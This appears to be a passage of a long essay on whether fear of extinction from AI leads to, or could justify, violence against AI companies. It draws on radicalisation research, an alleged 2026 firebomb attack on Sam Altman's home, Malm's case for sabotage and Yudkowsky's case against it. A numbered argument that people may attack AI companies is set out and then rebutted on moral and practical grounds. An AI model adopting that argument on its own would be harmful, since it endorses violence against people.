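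If burning empty buildings is terrorism, environmentalists had already committed it. Lanchester could not exclude all of them on the grounds that they were defending forests and animals rather than the climate. In June 2000 Jeffrey Luers set fire to three SUVs at a dealership in Eugene, Oregon, and said he wanted to draw attention to global warming. A judge sentenced him to more than 22 years in prison, which the courts later reduced to ten.

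Climate activists have broken the law more often since 2007, but they have rarely tried to hurt anyone. Carnegie Endowment's *Why Don’t More Climate Activists Turn to Sabotage?* (2025) distinguishes sabotage, which damages property, from obstruction, such as activists blocking a coal railway with their bodies. Much of what it describes is obstruction. In 2007, for example, six activists occupied the smokestack of the Kingsnorth coal plant in England. They argued in court that shutting the plant for a day had prevented greater damage elsewhere, and the jury acquitted them.

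Some activists have also committed sabotage. In 2016, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya set fire to six machines used to build the Dakota Access oil pipeline in Iowa, and later confessed publicly. The German group Ende Gelände has admitted damaging machinery and pipes at a gas terminal in 2022. A group called the Tyre Extinguishers targets SUVs in cities, much as Lanchester imagined. In January 2026, arsonists cut off electricity to tens of thousands of homes in Berlin for several days. A far-left group wrote a letter claiming responsibility and condemning the fossil fuel industry and AI's energy use.

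It is often hard to tell how much fear of climate catastrophe motivated such acts. Reznicek and Montoya spoke mainly about oil spills and corporate power, although their lawyer stressed that they also wanted to halt climate change. The letter from Berlin was an attack on capitalism as much as on emissions.

Fear of nuclear war has also led to sabotage. In 1980 eight Catholic pacifists, including the brothers Daniel and Philip Berrigan, entered a factory in Pennsylvania and hammered on the nose cones of nuclear missiles. Other Christian activists have since held dozens of similar protests, usually waiting for the police to arrive.

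Carnegie Endowment's article concludes that the near absence of climate violence seems even stranger than it did in 2007, because the crisis is now much deeper. But it also describes factors that make sabotage less likely, even among people who believe in the danger. An activist who risks arrest needs free time, money for a court case, and enough social connections to find work after a conviction. In Britain, a judge sentenced five members of Just Stop Oil to four years or more for their part in blocking a motorway. In Uganda, soldiers allegedly abducted and beat a man who campaigned against an oil pipeline. Climate change also lacks an obvious culprit, since almost everyone burns fossil fuels.

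### Radical opinions and radical acts

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko think the word "radicalisation" blurs the difference between coming to hold extreme opinions and coming to do extreme things. They picture each process as a pyramid, with most people at the bottom and very few at the top.

| Level | Pyramid of opinion | Pyramid of action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | People who feel personally obliged to use violence | Terrorists, who attack civilians |
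| Upper middle | People who think violence is justified | Radicals, who break the law for the cause |
| Lower middle | People who support the cause but not violence | Activists, who campaign legally |
| Bottom | People who don't support the cause | People who do nothing for it |

A person's place in the opinion pyramid does not determine their place in the action pyramid. A retired teacher may think that someone ought to blow up a pipeline but do nothing about it. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that about 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them. A young man may join an armed group because his brother belongs to it or because he wants excitement, and only later learn what it stands for. People also do not have to climb either pyramid one level at a time.

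Believing that a catastrophe is coming does not by itself put someone high in the pyramid of opinion. Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, but warning of a danger is different from arguing for violence. He resigned and spoke out, as an activist would. Readers who expected him to bomb data centres assumed that anyone with his forecast would reach the top of both pyramids.

Researchers have looked for what else distinguishes people who turn to violence. In 2021 Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies of radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Demographic factors such as education and income predicted little. Some of the better predictors, such as poor self-control, thrill-seeking and having friends who break the law, also predict ordinary crime.

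The most useful comparisons are between people who share an ideology but behave differently. In 2018 Gary LaFree and colleagues found that violent extremists in the United States were more likely than non-violent ones to have a criminal record, radical friends, a history of mental illness or no steady job. In 2015 Emily Corner and Paul Gill found signs of mental illness in about a third of terrorists who acted alone, but in fewer than one in twenty members of terrorist groups. One likely reason is that groups turn away recruits who seem unreliable.

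McCauley and Moskalenko also stress grievances over wrongs done to oneself or to people one cares about. They add that someone who has just lost a job, a home or a marriage has less to hold him back. In 2014 they suggested that lone attackers tend to fit one of two profiles. Some are isolated and mentally disordered, with a grievance and some experience of weapons. Others feel other people's suffering so strongly that they think they must do something about it themselves.

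An apocalyptic belief can be most dangerous when a leader and a close group build plans around it. In 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected Armageddon, released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The sect's leader and a small inner circle planned the attack, and most of its roughly 10,000 followers in Japan knew nothing about it.

These studies have limits. Many rely on news reports and court records, which contain more about people who attacked someone than about people who didn't. Most of the extremists were jihadists or belonged to the far right or far left, and hardly any were afraid of AI. Risk factors such as unemployment and mental illness are also very common, and almost none of the millions of people who have them will ever attack anyone for a cause.

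### One believer in 100,000

Suppose that 1,000,000 people believe a catastrophe is coming and ten of them attack someone. Even if every attacker is a believer, only 1 in 100,000 believers attacks anyone. People easily confuse the share of attackers who believe with the share of believers who attack, because journalists start with an attack and then look into the attacker's beliefs, and they have nothing to report about the other 999,990 believers.

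For example, about 100 million American adults think they are living in the end times, judging by the Pew survey. If a thousand of them each committed one violent act because of that belief over a year, newspapers would have almost three attacks a day to report, but only 1 in 100,000 believers would have been violent.

A belief can increase the risk of violence even if nearly everyone who holds it is peaceful. Suppose 10 of a million believers attack someone, while 100 of 100 million other people do so for other reasons. Believers are then ten times as likely to attack, but 99.999% of them are peaceful. Someone who wants to frighten the public about believers can accurately quote the first figure, and someone who wants to defend them can accurately quote the second.

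Because so few people who fear catastrophe become violent, the absence of violence is almost no evidence of insincerity. A critic who was 90% sure that Coxon believed what he wrote should still be about 89.9999% sure after learning that Coxon has not attacked anyone.

Attackers are so rare that they are very hard to spot in advance. If ten in a million believers would become attackers, a questionnaire that identified 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about ten attackers and 10,000 harmless people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged would be dangerous, even though this questionnaire would be far better than any real test.

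### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that in the early hours of 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. He then allegedly tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

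*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes the alleged motive. Villalobos writes that police found Moreno-Gama carrying a three-part document that he had apparently written. One part, about "our impending extinction", discussed the danger of AI. In another, he allegedly said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He also allegedly wrote that, if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere".

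If he wrote this, he accepted part of the argument that "if you believed that, you would act", because he thought people would doubt his sincerity unless he used violence himself. But he expected them to doubt his call for others to kill, and very few of those who warn about extinction have made such a call.

He had spent time in online groups of people worried about AI, including a public server on the chat platform Discord run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. According to PauseAI (2026), he joined the server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but the moderators warned him about one they considered ambiguous. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone organising a petition could have written the same words, though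 they sound like a threat when read after an attack.

His messages elsewhere were more explicit. Mills (2026), in *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*, describes finding him on the Discord server of Stop AI, another campaign group. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He had asked whether he would be banned for talking about violence. When one of Mills's colleagues asked what he meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. Mills interviewed him in January 2026, about three months before the attack.

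Both groups condemned the attack. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told Duffy (*The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*) that it was "the opposite of everything we stand for", and the group said Moreno-Gama had never been a formal member. Stop AI said he stopped posting after learning that talk of violence would get him banned. It also said its current leaders were deeply committed to non-violence and that it had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" the year before.

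At the accused man's first court appearance, his public defender, Diamond Ward, attributed the attack to an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime, at best", according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) quotes her saying that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

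San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, however, alleges that the defendant tried to kill both Altman and a security guard (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty on 5 May to the state charges, which include two counts of attempted murder and carry a sentence of 19 years to life.

Moreno-Gama also faces two federal charges, one over the destruction of property and one over an unregistered firearm, a term that legally includes firebombs. In the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the local federal prosecutor promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

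Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release the suspect before trial. At the bail hearing in May, described in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, Ward said the suspect had no criminal history, had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor answered that he had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Wine, ruling only on bail, not on the charges, accepted that the suspect might be seriously mentally ill but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public.

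In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The report does not show that she knew of any plan.

He was in court again on 8 July. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of standing trial. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. She also said that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. No court had yet ruled on his guilt.

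Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can plan for weeks while psychotic. Illness also doesn't rule out fear of AI as a motive. Many healthy people expect AI to cause extinction, so the belief alone isn't a symptom, but psychosis could change what a frightened person thinks he has to do about it. The defence's account includes several of the risk factors from the research, including a recent crisis and a history of mental illness, but not others, since he had a job, family support and, according to Ward, no criminal record.

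### Attacks over other grievances

A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired into the home of an Indianapolis city councilman. The city had recently approved a data centre in his district, and a note at his door read "no data centers". Duffy treats both attacks as part of a wider hostility to AI, but the note doesn't mention extinction. People object to data centres because of noise, electricity prices or water use, and someone who thinks AI is useless might object more strongly than someone who thinks it may take over the world.

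People attack the technology industry for different reasons, so counting every attack as motivated by fear of extinction would exaggerate how often that fear leads to violence. Some of the vandals who have damaged robotaxis and delivery robots may fear for their jobs, and others may just enjoy breaking things. Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, hated modern technology mainly because he thought it destroyed human freedom.

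Even so, one or two attacks are too few to establish a rate. If fear of extinction caused an average of five attacks a year, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no more than one in a given year. If it caused an average of one attack every ten years, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing at least one in a given year. The attack on Altman's home, even if the allegations are true, is therefore compatible with very different levels of danger.

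### Do warnings of extinction share the blame?

After the attack, some prominent people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to grouping all critics together as "doomers" and to suggesting that they should not voice their concerns. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe said that his impression of them had changed and that Lehane had acknowledged legitimate reasons to have questions about AI.

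People who warn about extinction also condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence would be immoral even if it worked.

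A warning can contribute to an attack even if the person who gave it condemns the attack afterwards. If Moreno-Gama attacked Altman's home because he feared extinction, he probably got that fear from somebody. But contributing to an attack is different from being to blame for it. Suppose a doctor tells a family that fumes from a factory are making their son ill, and an uncle then attacks the factory's manager. He would not have done it without the diagnosis, yet few people would blame the doctor. More would blame her if she had also said that somebody ought to punish the manager.

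Both critics of AI and the heads of several AI companies have told the public that AI might kill everyone. In May 2023, for example, Altman signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If such warnings are irresponsible, that criticism applies to the company heads as well.

The best argument for caution is that warnings now reach so many people. If a message reaches 100 million people and moves one in ten million of them to violence, it produces ten attackers. Nobody knows whether the true rate is one in ten million, one in a billion or zero. The number of people who respond to the same message by writing to a legislator or joining a peaceful group is also unknown.

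The wording of a warning may matter more than how grave it is. In experiments published in 2014, Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans political advertisements that were identical except that some used mild metaphors of fighting. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. Kalmoe measured opinions rather than acts, and the advertisements were not about extinction. Still, the result suggests that speakers can reduce the risk of violence when describing a terrible danger by leaving out talk of war and enemies.

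People who think the warnings are nonsense should take the same care. Someone who tells believers that they would be bombing data centres if they were sincere usually means to mock them, but a frightened and unstable reader could take the remark as a challenge. There is no evidence that Moreno-Gama read such a remark.

Campaign groups have to decide what to do with members who start to talk about violence. Banning them makes the group's position clear and keeps such talk away from others, but it may cut a troubled person off from people who would argue with him. Fournes told Duffy that PauseAI exists to give people "a peaceful, democratic path" for their concerns, and he worries that much darker movements could emerge.

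## Would a real danger of extinction justify unlawful force?

Very few people who fear extinction attack anyone, but some critics think more of them would if they followed their own principles. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published after the attack on Sam Altman's home, makes one such argument. It grants that the campaign groups' condemnations seem sincere, but asks what moral framework lets people who expect everyone to die do no more than write articles and give speeches. A critic named Campbell made a similar claim in the title of the essay that the Hacker News users were discussing, *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*.

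Dossier's argument relies on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. On that view, the worse a danger is, the more harm a person may do to avert it. Believers may prefer petitions and new laws, but Dossier argues that if legislators do nothing and the companies keep building, there is "no logical ceiling on justified action".

Many people who fear AI are not utilitarians, but saying so is not enough to answer the argument. Most of us think that you may break down a neighbour's door to put out a fire, and that you may injure a man to stop him poisoning a reservoir. Anyone who accepts these exceptions has to explain why a danger to everyone on Earth isn't another. The duty version is therefore strongest when it starts from ordinary beliefs about emergencies:

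1. AI companies will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops them.
2. Peaceful methods will not stop them in time.
3. Attacking the companies would make the disaster less likely.
4. People may use force against those who are about to kill others, if nothing else will prevent it.
5. So people may attack the companies, and perhaps they ought to.

### Malm's case for sabotage

Andreas Malm accepts much the same reasoning about the climate. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), he complains that the crisis gets worse every year while activists' tactics stay the same, and he wants some of them to start destroying property while peaceful protest continues. *What to do about climate change (3)* (Robeyns, 2022) explains that Malm thinks the movements against slavery and apartheid and for women's votes succeeded after some of their members turned to destroying property, which made the peaceful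 majority's demands more acceptable to mainstream politicians.

In a review titled *Andreas Malm, How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, Armstrong describes Malm's moral defence of destroying property. Malm admits that it is wrong without a powerful reason. He then borrows tests from just war theory, which deals with when and how people may fight. The harm done must be proportionate to the harm it prevents, and the action should have some prospect of success. He applies the second test loosely, because a strict version would condemn the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, in which Polish fighters rose against the German occupation and lost.

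Malm writes that "it would be catastrophic for the movement if any part of it used terrorism". Armstrong takes this as a judgement about strategy, and thinks Malm is careful not to rule out violence against people on moral grounds. Brian Martin (2024), in *Sabotage is the wrong climate radicalism*, instead reads Malm as saying that saboteurs should always avoid harming humans. If Armstrong is right, nothing in Malm's position would forbid attacks on people if sabotage failed and such attacks looked likely to work, which is the feature that worries Dossier.

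Martin's main objection is that Malm has little evidence that sabotage helps. Malm once joined a group that let down the tyres of SUVs in wealthy parts of Stockholm and left leaflets explaining why. He reports that many owners were furious but doesn't say whether any bought a smaller car. Martin also disputes Malm's reading of history, arguing that he assumes violence was essential whenever a successful campaign included some. Some suffragettes broke windows and started fires, and British women later won the vote, but they may have won it in spite of the fires.

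Martin also thinks that sabotage gives up the sympathy that peaceful protest can win. In 1930, police in India beat unarmed people marching on the salt works at Dharasana, and the marchers won sympathy because they didn't hit back. Saboteurs rarely get such sympathy, because they look like the aggressors. Sabotage also involves fewer people, since most saboteurs are in practice young and fit, whereas children, old people and disabled people can join a march.

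Malm himself says that only states can complete the move away from fossil fuels. Armstrong and Robeyns ask how letting down a stranger's tyres would make a state do that. People who want to stop AI by force face the same question, and Yudkowsky thinks they have no answer.

### Yudkowsky's case against private violence

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky points out that AI research can continue wherever it is legal. If Iceland were the only country that allowed large data centres, a superintelligence built there could still kill people in every other country. Driving an AI company out of one city therefore does not protect the families who live there.

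He then argues that nobody in the industry is indispensable. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies, which would also buy the chips Google no longer wanted. If the person about to make the next important discovery died, someone else would make it a few months later.

Here AI differs from Malm's problem. Campaigners who prevent one coal-fired power station from being built make the world slightly cooler than it would otherwise be, even if every other station stays open. But closing 5% of AI research would only delay extinction slightly, not save 5% of humanity.

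Finally, he says, violence costs a movement the sympathy of politicians and the public. Other writers who fear AI raise further objections. According to *You Can't Trust Violence*, governments could use attacks to justify crackdowns on dissent and might start to treat AI as a national security issue, which would make international cooperation harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* points out that states and corporations are far better at violence than campaigners are, and that attacks on individuals would probably drive talent and money to more secure places. Yudkowsky concludes that only a worldwide ban enforced by governments could prevent extinction.

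One commenter on his post thinks he misrepresents how an attacker reasons, because Altman has some influence on AI, whereas killing puppies has nothing to do with cancer. The commenter suggests comparing the attacker to a parent who kills cigarette smokers to stop his daughter's cancer coming back. This comparison is better because the parent has picked a real cause of cancer but has not asked whether removing it would help.

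Another commenter objects that even a short delay is useful, because it gives governments time to legislate and researchers time to make AI safer. Yudkowsky's account allows for delays of a few months, so he overstates when he says that impeding one company changes nothing.

Suppose an attack delayed extinction by three months. That would give eight billion people a total of two billion extra years of life. But a treaty that prevented extinction would save 320 billion years of life if those people then lived another 40 years on average. An attack that made such a treaty even 0.7 percentage points less likely would do more harm than good. If we also count future generations, an even smaller setback to the treaty would outweigh the delay. Yudkowsky's argument thus depends mainly on the claim that attacks make a treaty less likely, and much less on the claim that they achieve nothing.

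He has another argument for young readers who might be tempted by violence. Some supporters of faster AI development have mocked believers for not being violent, and he infers that these supporters expect violence to help their own side. This is weak evidence, because people often taunt each other without working out who would benefit, and according to a commenter, at least one of the posts he quotes was a joke meant to make the same point he does.

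### Predictable force

Yudkowsky does want governments to use force if they have to. His 2023 article in TIME, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down", called for a worldwide ban on training the largest AI systems and for governments to track the chips needed for it. If a country defied the ban, he wanted the others to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

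In the 2026 post he gives the example of North Korea stealing chips and building a secret data centre. He says the United States and China should tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless it shuts the data centre down. He thinks this warning makes a strike less likely to be needed, because wars often start when one country fails to realise what another will do.

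He did not call for "nuking datacenters" in the TIME article, although some critics say he did. But in a podcast interview shortly before the article, he imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of chips. He later withdrew the remark.

He argues that people can foresee and avoid such an airstrike more easily than a firebomb. In a well-run country, someone who pays her taxes knows that the police won't come for her over them. Altman could likewise avoid any force used to uphold a ban on superintelligence by not building it. An attacker could also announce a rule and promise to leave AI executives alone if they resign. But nobody could know how many other attackers there were or what each wanted, so obeying one would not make anybody safe.

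Commenters on the post point out that states can be unpredictable and that rebels sometimes defend the law. One argues that in the English Civil War, Parliament fought Charles I to defend rules that the king was breaking. A reader in Russia describes laws so broad that everybody breaks them, which lets the government punish whomever it likes. Yudkowsky specifies that he means high-functioning states, but his treaty would also have to work in the others.

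The legality of bombing North Korea is also doubtful. The United Nations Charter lets states use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and lawyers would disagree about whether an unfinished AI counts as an armed attack. Yudkowsky admits that predictable force can still be terribly unjust. Predictability is a reason to prefer a treaty to a firebomb, but it does not show that it would be right to enforce the treaty with airstrikes.

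### "It wouldn't work" and "it would be wrong"

Campbell replies that Yudkowsky argues against violence on the grounds that it doesn't work, when he should argue that it is wrong. This complaint is serious because if attacks are objectionable only when they fail, a believer who found one that would succeed would have no reason to refrain.

The post does contain moral language. Yudkowsky calls attacks "bad unlawful things", says people would be right to be frightened by them, and hopes everyone will survive, "Sam Altman too". But he assumes the attacks are wrong instead of arguing that they are. He explains that some readers would not believe him if he said that people who fear extinction have morals, whereas the reply that violence would not work "answers for all".

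According to a commenter, when people on X asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked, he answered "no I didn't say that" and linked to his 2008 essay about ends and means. The commenter adds that others in AI safety called the attack on Altman's home evil but doubted that the word would persuade anyone considering terrorism. So Campbell is roughly right about the post, but he is wrong if he means that people who fear AI have no other objection to violence. Mowshowitz, for one, thinks violence is wrong even when it works.

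A standard example in moral philosophy shows what such an objection could be. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy man has come in for a check-up. She could save all five by secretly killing him and using his organs. Almost everyone thinks she must not, even though more people would live. This is a moral constraint, and many philosophers explain it by the man's rights. His life belongs to him, and other people's needs don't give the surgeon permission to take it, no matter how many people she could save.

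A guard at an AI company has the same right as anyone else not to be burned. He has that right whether an attack is certain to fail or certain to delay AI by a year.

### Could an attack count as defence?

The healthy man in the surgery is not threatening anybody, but according to the duty version, AI companies are. Most people accept that we may use force against an attacker to protect his victims. Philosophers and lawyers usually allow this only if four conditions are all met: the threat is imminent, the force is necessary, the harm is proportionate, and the person harmed is liable, meaning that he has done something that removes his right not to be harmed in this way.

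If a man tells his wife he will kill her next year, she may not shoot him today, because she can still leave him or go to the police. By this standard, extinction by AI is not yet imminent, since even Jacob Coxon said that current models are not intelligent enough to cause it. But some philosophers think imminence matters only because it usually means that force is necessary. If a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her on Friday, and her only chance to overpower him is on Monday, she needn't wait until Friday. A believer might say that humanity is in the prisoner's position, because nobody will be able to stop a superintelligence once it exists.

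He would then have to show that force is necessary. The prisoner has no other way out, but people who fear AI can still campaign, go to court, stand for election and negotiate. These methods may be slow, but they have effects. Yudkowsky describes telling the backers of a proposed American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a provision against exporting chips to countries without similar rules. Force must also be able to avert the threat, and if his account of the industry is right, killing an executive would not do that.

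Proportionality requires weighing the harm an attack causes against the harm that the attack itself would prevent, not all the harm that AI might do. It may look like the easiest condition to meet because hardly any harm is as bad as extinction, but an attack with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people would save eight in expectation, and it might well kill someone. Counting the unborn would make the number enormous again, but only by the reasoning of Pascal's mugger, in which a tiny chance of a large enough benefit outweighs any ordinary harm.

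The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a person becomes liable to defensive harm by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. An executive who says in public that his product could kill everyone, and builds it anyway, would bear some responsibility if it did. If he honestly thinks he is making the outcome safer than his rivals would, that may reduce his responsibility without removing it. But on McMahan's view, nobody is liable to harm that would not help to avert the threat. Hurting an executive whom the company can replace would be a kind of private punishment, which defence does not justify.

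A cleaner, a night guard or a child asleep in the house has even less to answer for, because they are not threatening humanity. Thousands of researchers do contribute a little to AI. But another philosopher, Seth Lazar, has pointed out that if small contributions were enough to make people liable in war, soldiers could legitimately kill almost anyone, because ordinary taxpayers help to pay for armies. In the case of AI, the legitimate targets would include people who subscribe to a chatbot and pensioners whose funds own shares in Nvidia.

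Someone who attacks only empty buildings has less to justify, because owners can replace property and their right to it can be overridden more easily in an emergency. He still has to show that the damage is necessary and would help, and be sure that the building is empty and any fire won't spread. The economist John Quiggin, commenting on Robeyns's article, notes that bombs regularly go off early and kill people nearby, including their makers. Peaceful protest can also do serious harm. Armstrong mentions roadblocks that stop ambulances, and suggests that the line between violent and non-violent action may matter less than people think.

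### When disaster is great enough

Some philosophers who accept moral constraints think those constraints can be overridden when the consequences of respecting them are bad enough. On this view, called threshold deontology, a surgeon may not kill one man to save five, but she might be permitted to kill him to save a million. If there is any such threshold, the death of everyone on Earth must be above it.

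Larry Alexander and other critics object that any threshold would be arbitrary. If it were 1,000 lives, killing one person would be allowed to save 1,000 people but not 999, and it is hard to see why one more life should matter so much. A defender can reply that a threshold can exist without being exact, just as some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest.

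The best-known example of such a view comes from war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that armies must not deliberately kill civilians, but he makes an exception for what Winston Churchill called a "supreme emergency", in which the danger is both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Walzer thinks Britain may have been in this position when it began bombing German cities, because a Nazi victory seemed near and Britain had no other way to strike at Germany. But the emergency was over long before the bombing reached its peak, and he condemns the later raids, which killed most of the victims. He also thinks leaders who use the exception are still guilty of killing innocent people.

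Extinction would certainly be horrifying enough for Walzer's exception, but he grants the exception to political communities and not to private persons, who may attack only their attackers even when their own lives are in danger. In a later essay on terrorism, he adds that last resort is hard to reach, because people have to try everything else first and try most political methods more than once.

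The philosopher C. A. J. Coady finds this unfair to groups without a state. If a government may kill the innocent to save its people, he sees no good reason why a persecuted minority could not claim the same right. He would rather deny the exception to everyone, partly because leaders too easily persuade themselves that their own emergency is supreme. Igor Primoratz keeps a narrower exception. It covers only disasters such as the extermination of a whole people, and only if there are very good reasons to think that the killing will prevent the disaster and that nothing else will.

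Even philosophers who think a moral constraint may be broken to prevent disaster require that breaking it would prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky claims that attacks would not work, which would rule them out on this view. For those who think constraints may never be broken, the victims' rights are enough to rule attacks out. The two groups disagree only about an imaginary case in which extinction is certain, every peaceful method has failed, and one killing would undoubtedly prevent extinction. Many in the first group would permit that killing, and would have to admit this if a critic asked. But no real attacker could know that he was in such a case.

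### The chance of being wrong

In an older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that humans run on "corrupted hardware". Our ancestors gained from seizing power, and they did it most successfully when they sincerely believed they were acting for the good of the tribe. If we have inherited this tendency, the feeling that a terrible act would help everybody is poor evidence that it would. He therefore recommends a rule against murder that holds even when murder seems to be for the common good.

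A philosopher may stipulate that killing one person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky replies that a human can never have that certainty, although he admits that this seems to him like a dodge. The reply is much stronger outside thought experiments. Suppose 100 people each become convinced that killing one person will save five, and only two of them are right. If all 100 act, they kill 100 people and save ten. All of them would have done better to follow the rule against killing, including the two who were right, because those two had no way of knowing that they were the exceptions.

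This doesn't fully answer Campbell. Yudkowsky says that his rule is "still ultimately consequentialism", and that he would not extend it to a society of AIs whose judgement could be trusted. His objection is still that murder leads to bad results, though it now applies to a way of thinking and not just to a single act. His evolutionary explanation also fits a politician who gains power by cancelling an election better than a man who throws a firebomb and can expect to go to prison. But the man may still want to feel important or to prove something to other people, and these wishes can also distort his judgement.

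A further problem arises when many people face the same choice. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want only the common good, and any of whom could take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on her own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should, because it takes only one member who overestimates the benefits.

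Suppose an attack would do more harm than good, and each person who considers it has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite.

| Number of people considering it | Chance that at least one wrongly decides to act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

If 1,000 well-meaning people are each 99% reliable and their errors are independent, at least one of them will almost certainly make the mistake of acting. Real people read the same arguments, so their errors are not independent and the true figures would differ. But the person who acts will still tend to be the one whose judgement is furthest off. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide.

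*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that progress often depends on people who act without general approval, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Scientists who published forbidden ideas and officials who leaked evidence of crimes would often have violated it. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but a poor defence of violence, since other people can reject a mistaken book but can't bring back someone who has been killed.

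The curse is also avoidable. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that it does not affect every group of agents. Someone who knows about the problem can correct for it by asking why nobody else has acted. Thousands of people have thought about extinction by AI for years, and nearly all of them have decided against violence. A would-be attacker has to believe he understands the situation better than they do, and he should consider how likely that is.

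### Do violent campaigns succeed?

Yudkowsky refers to statistics when he says that non-violent movements succeed more often, but he doesn't name a study. The most influential research, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or free a territory (Epicenter, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*). Their 2008 article reported that 53% of the non-violent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) explains the difference mainly by the number of participants. More people are willing to join a strike than a guerrilla army, and a government can't function if enough of its citizens stop cooperating.

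This evidence is weaker than it looks. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reran the book's eight main statistical models, which try to separate the effect of non-violence from other differences between campaigns. The estimates were the same, but in three of the models the effect of non-violence was not statistically significant, although the book had marked it as highly significant. According to a footnote in the book, the marks referred to a joint test of non-violence and the number of participants. In the model that controlled for the most factors, the standard error (0.68) was larger than the estimated effect (0.43).

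Dworschak also suspects that failed non-violent campaigns are missing from the data. Few people outside a country hear about a protest movement that fades away, whereas a failed armed rebellion causes deaths that newspapers report. Another political scientist, Fabrice Lehoucq, listed 13 South American campaigns that he thought Chenoweth and Stephan had overlooked. Eleven were non-violent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed non-violent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result.

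Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also conclude that the book misreported some results and that its findings do not hold up under modest changes to the models. They stress that this "is not evidence that nonviolence backfires". The data do not show that non-violent campaigns have a large general advantage.

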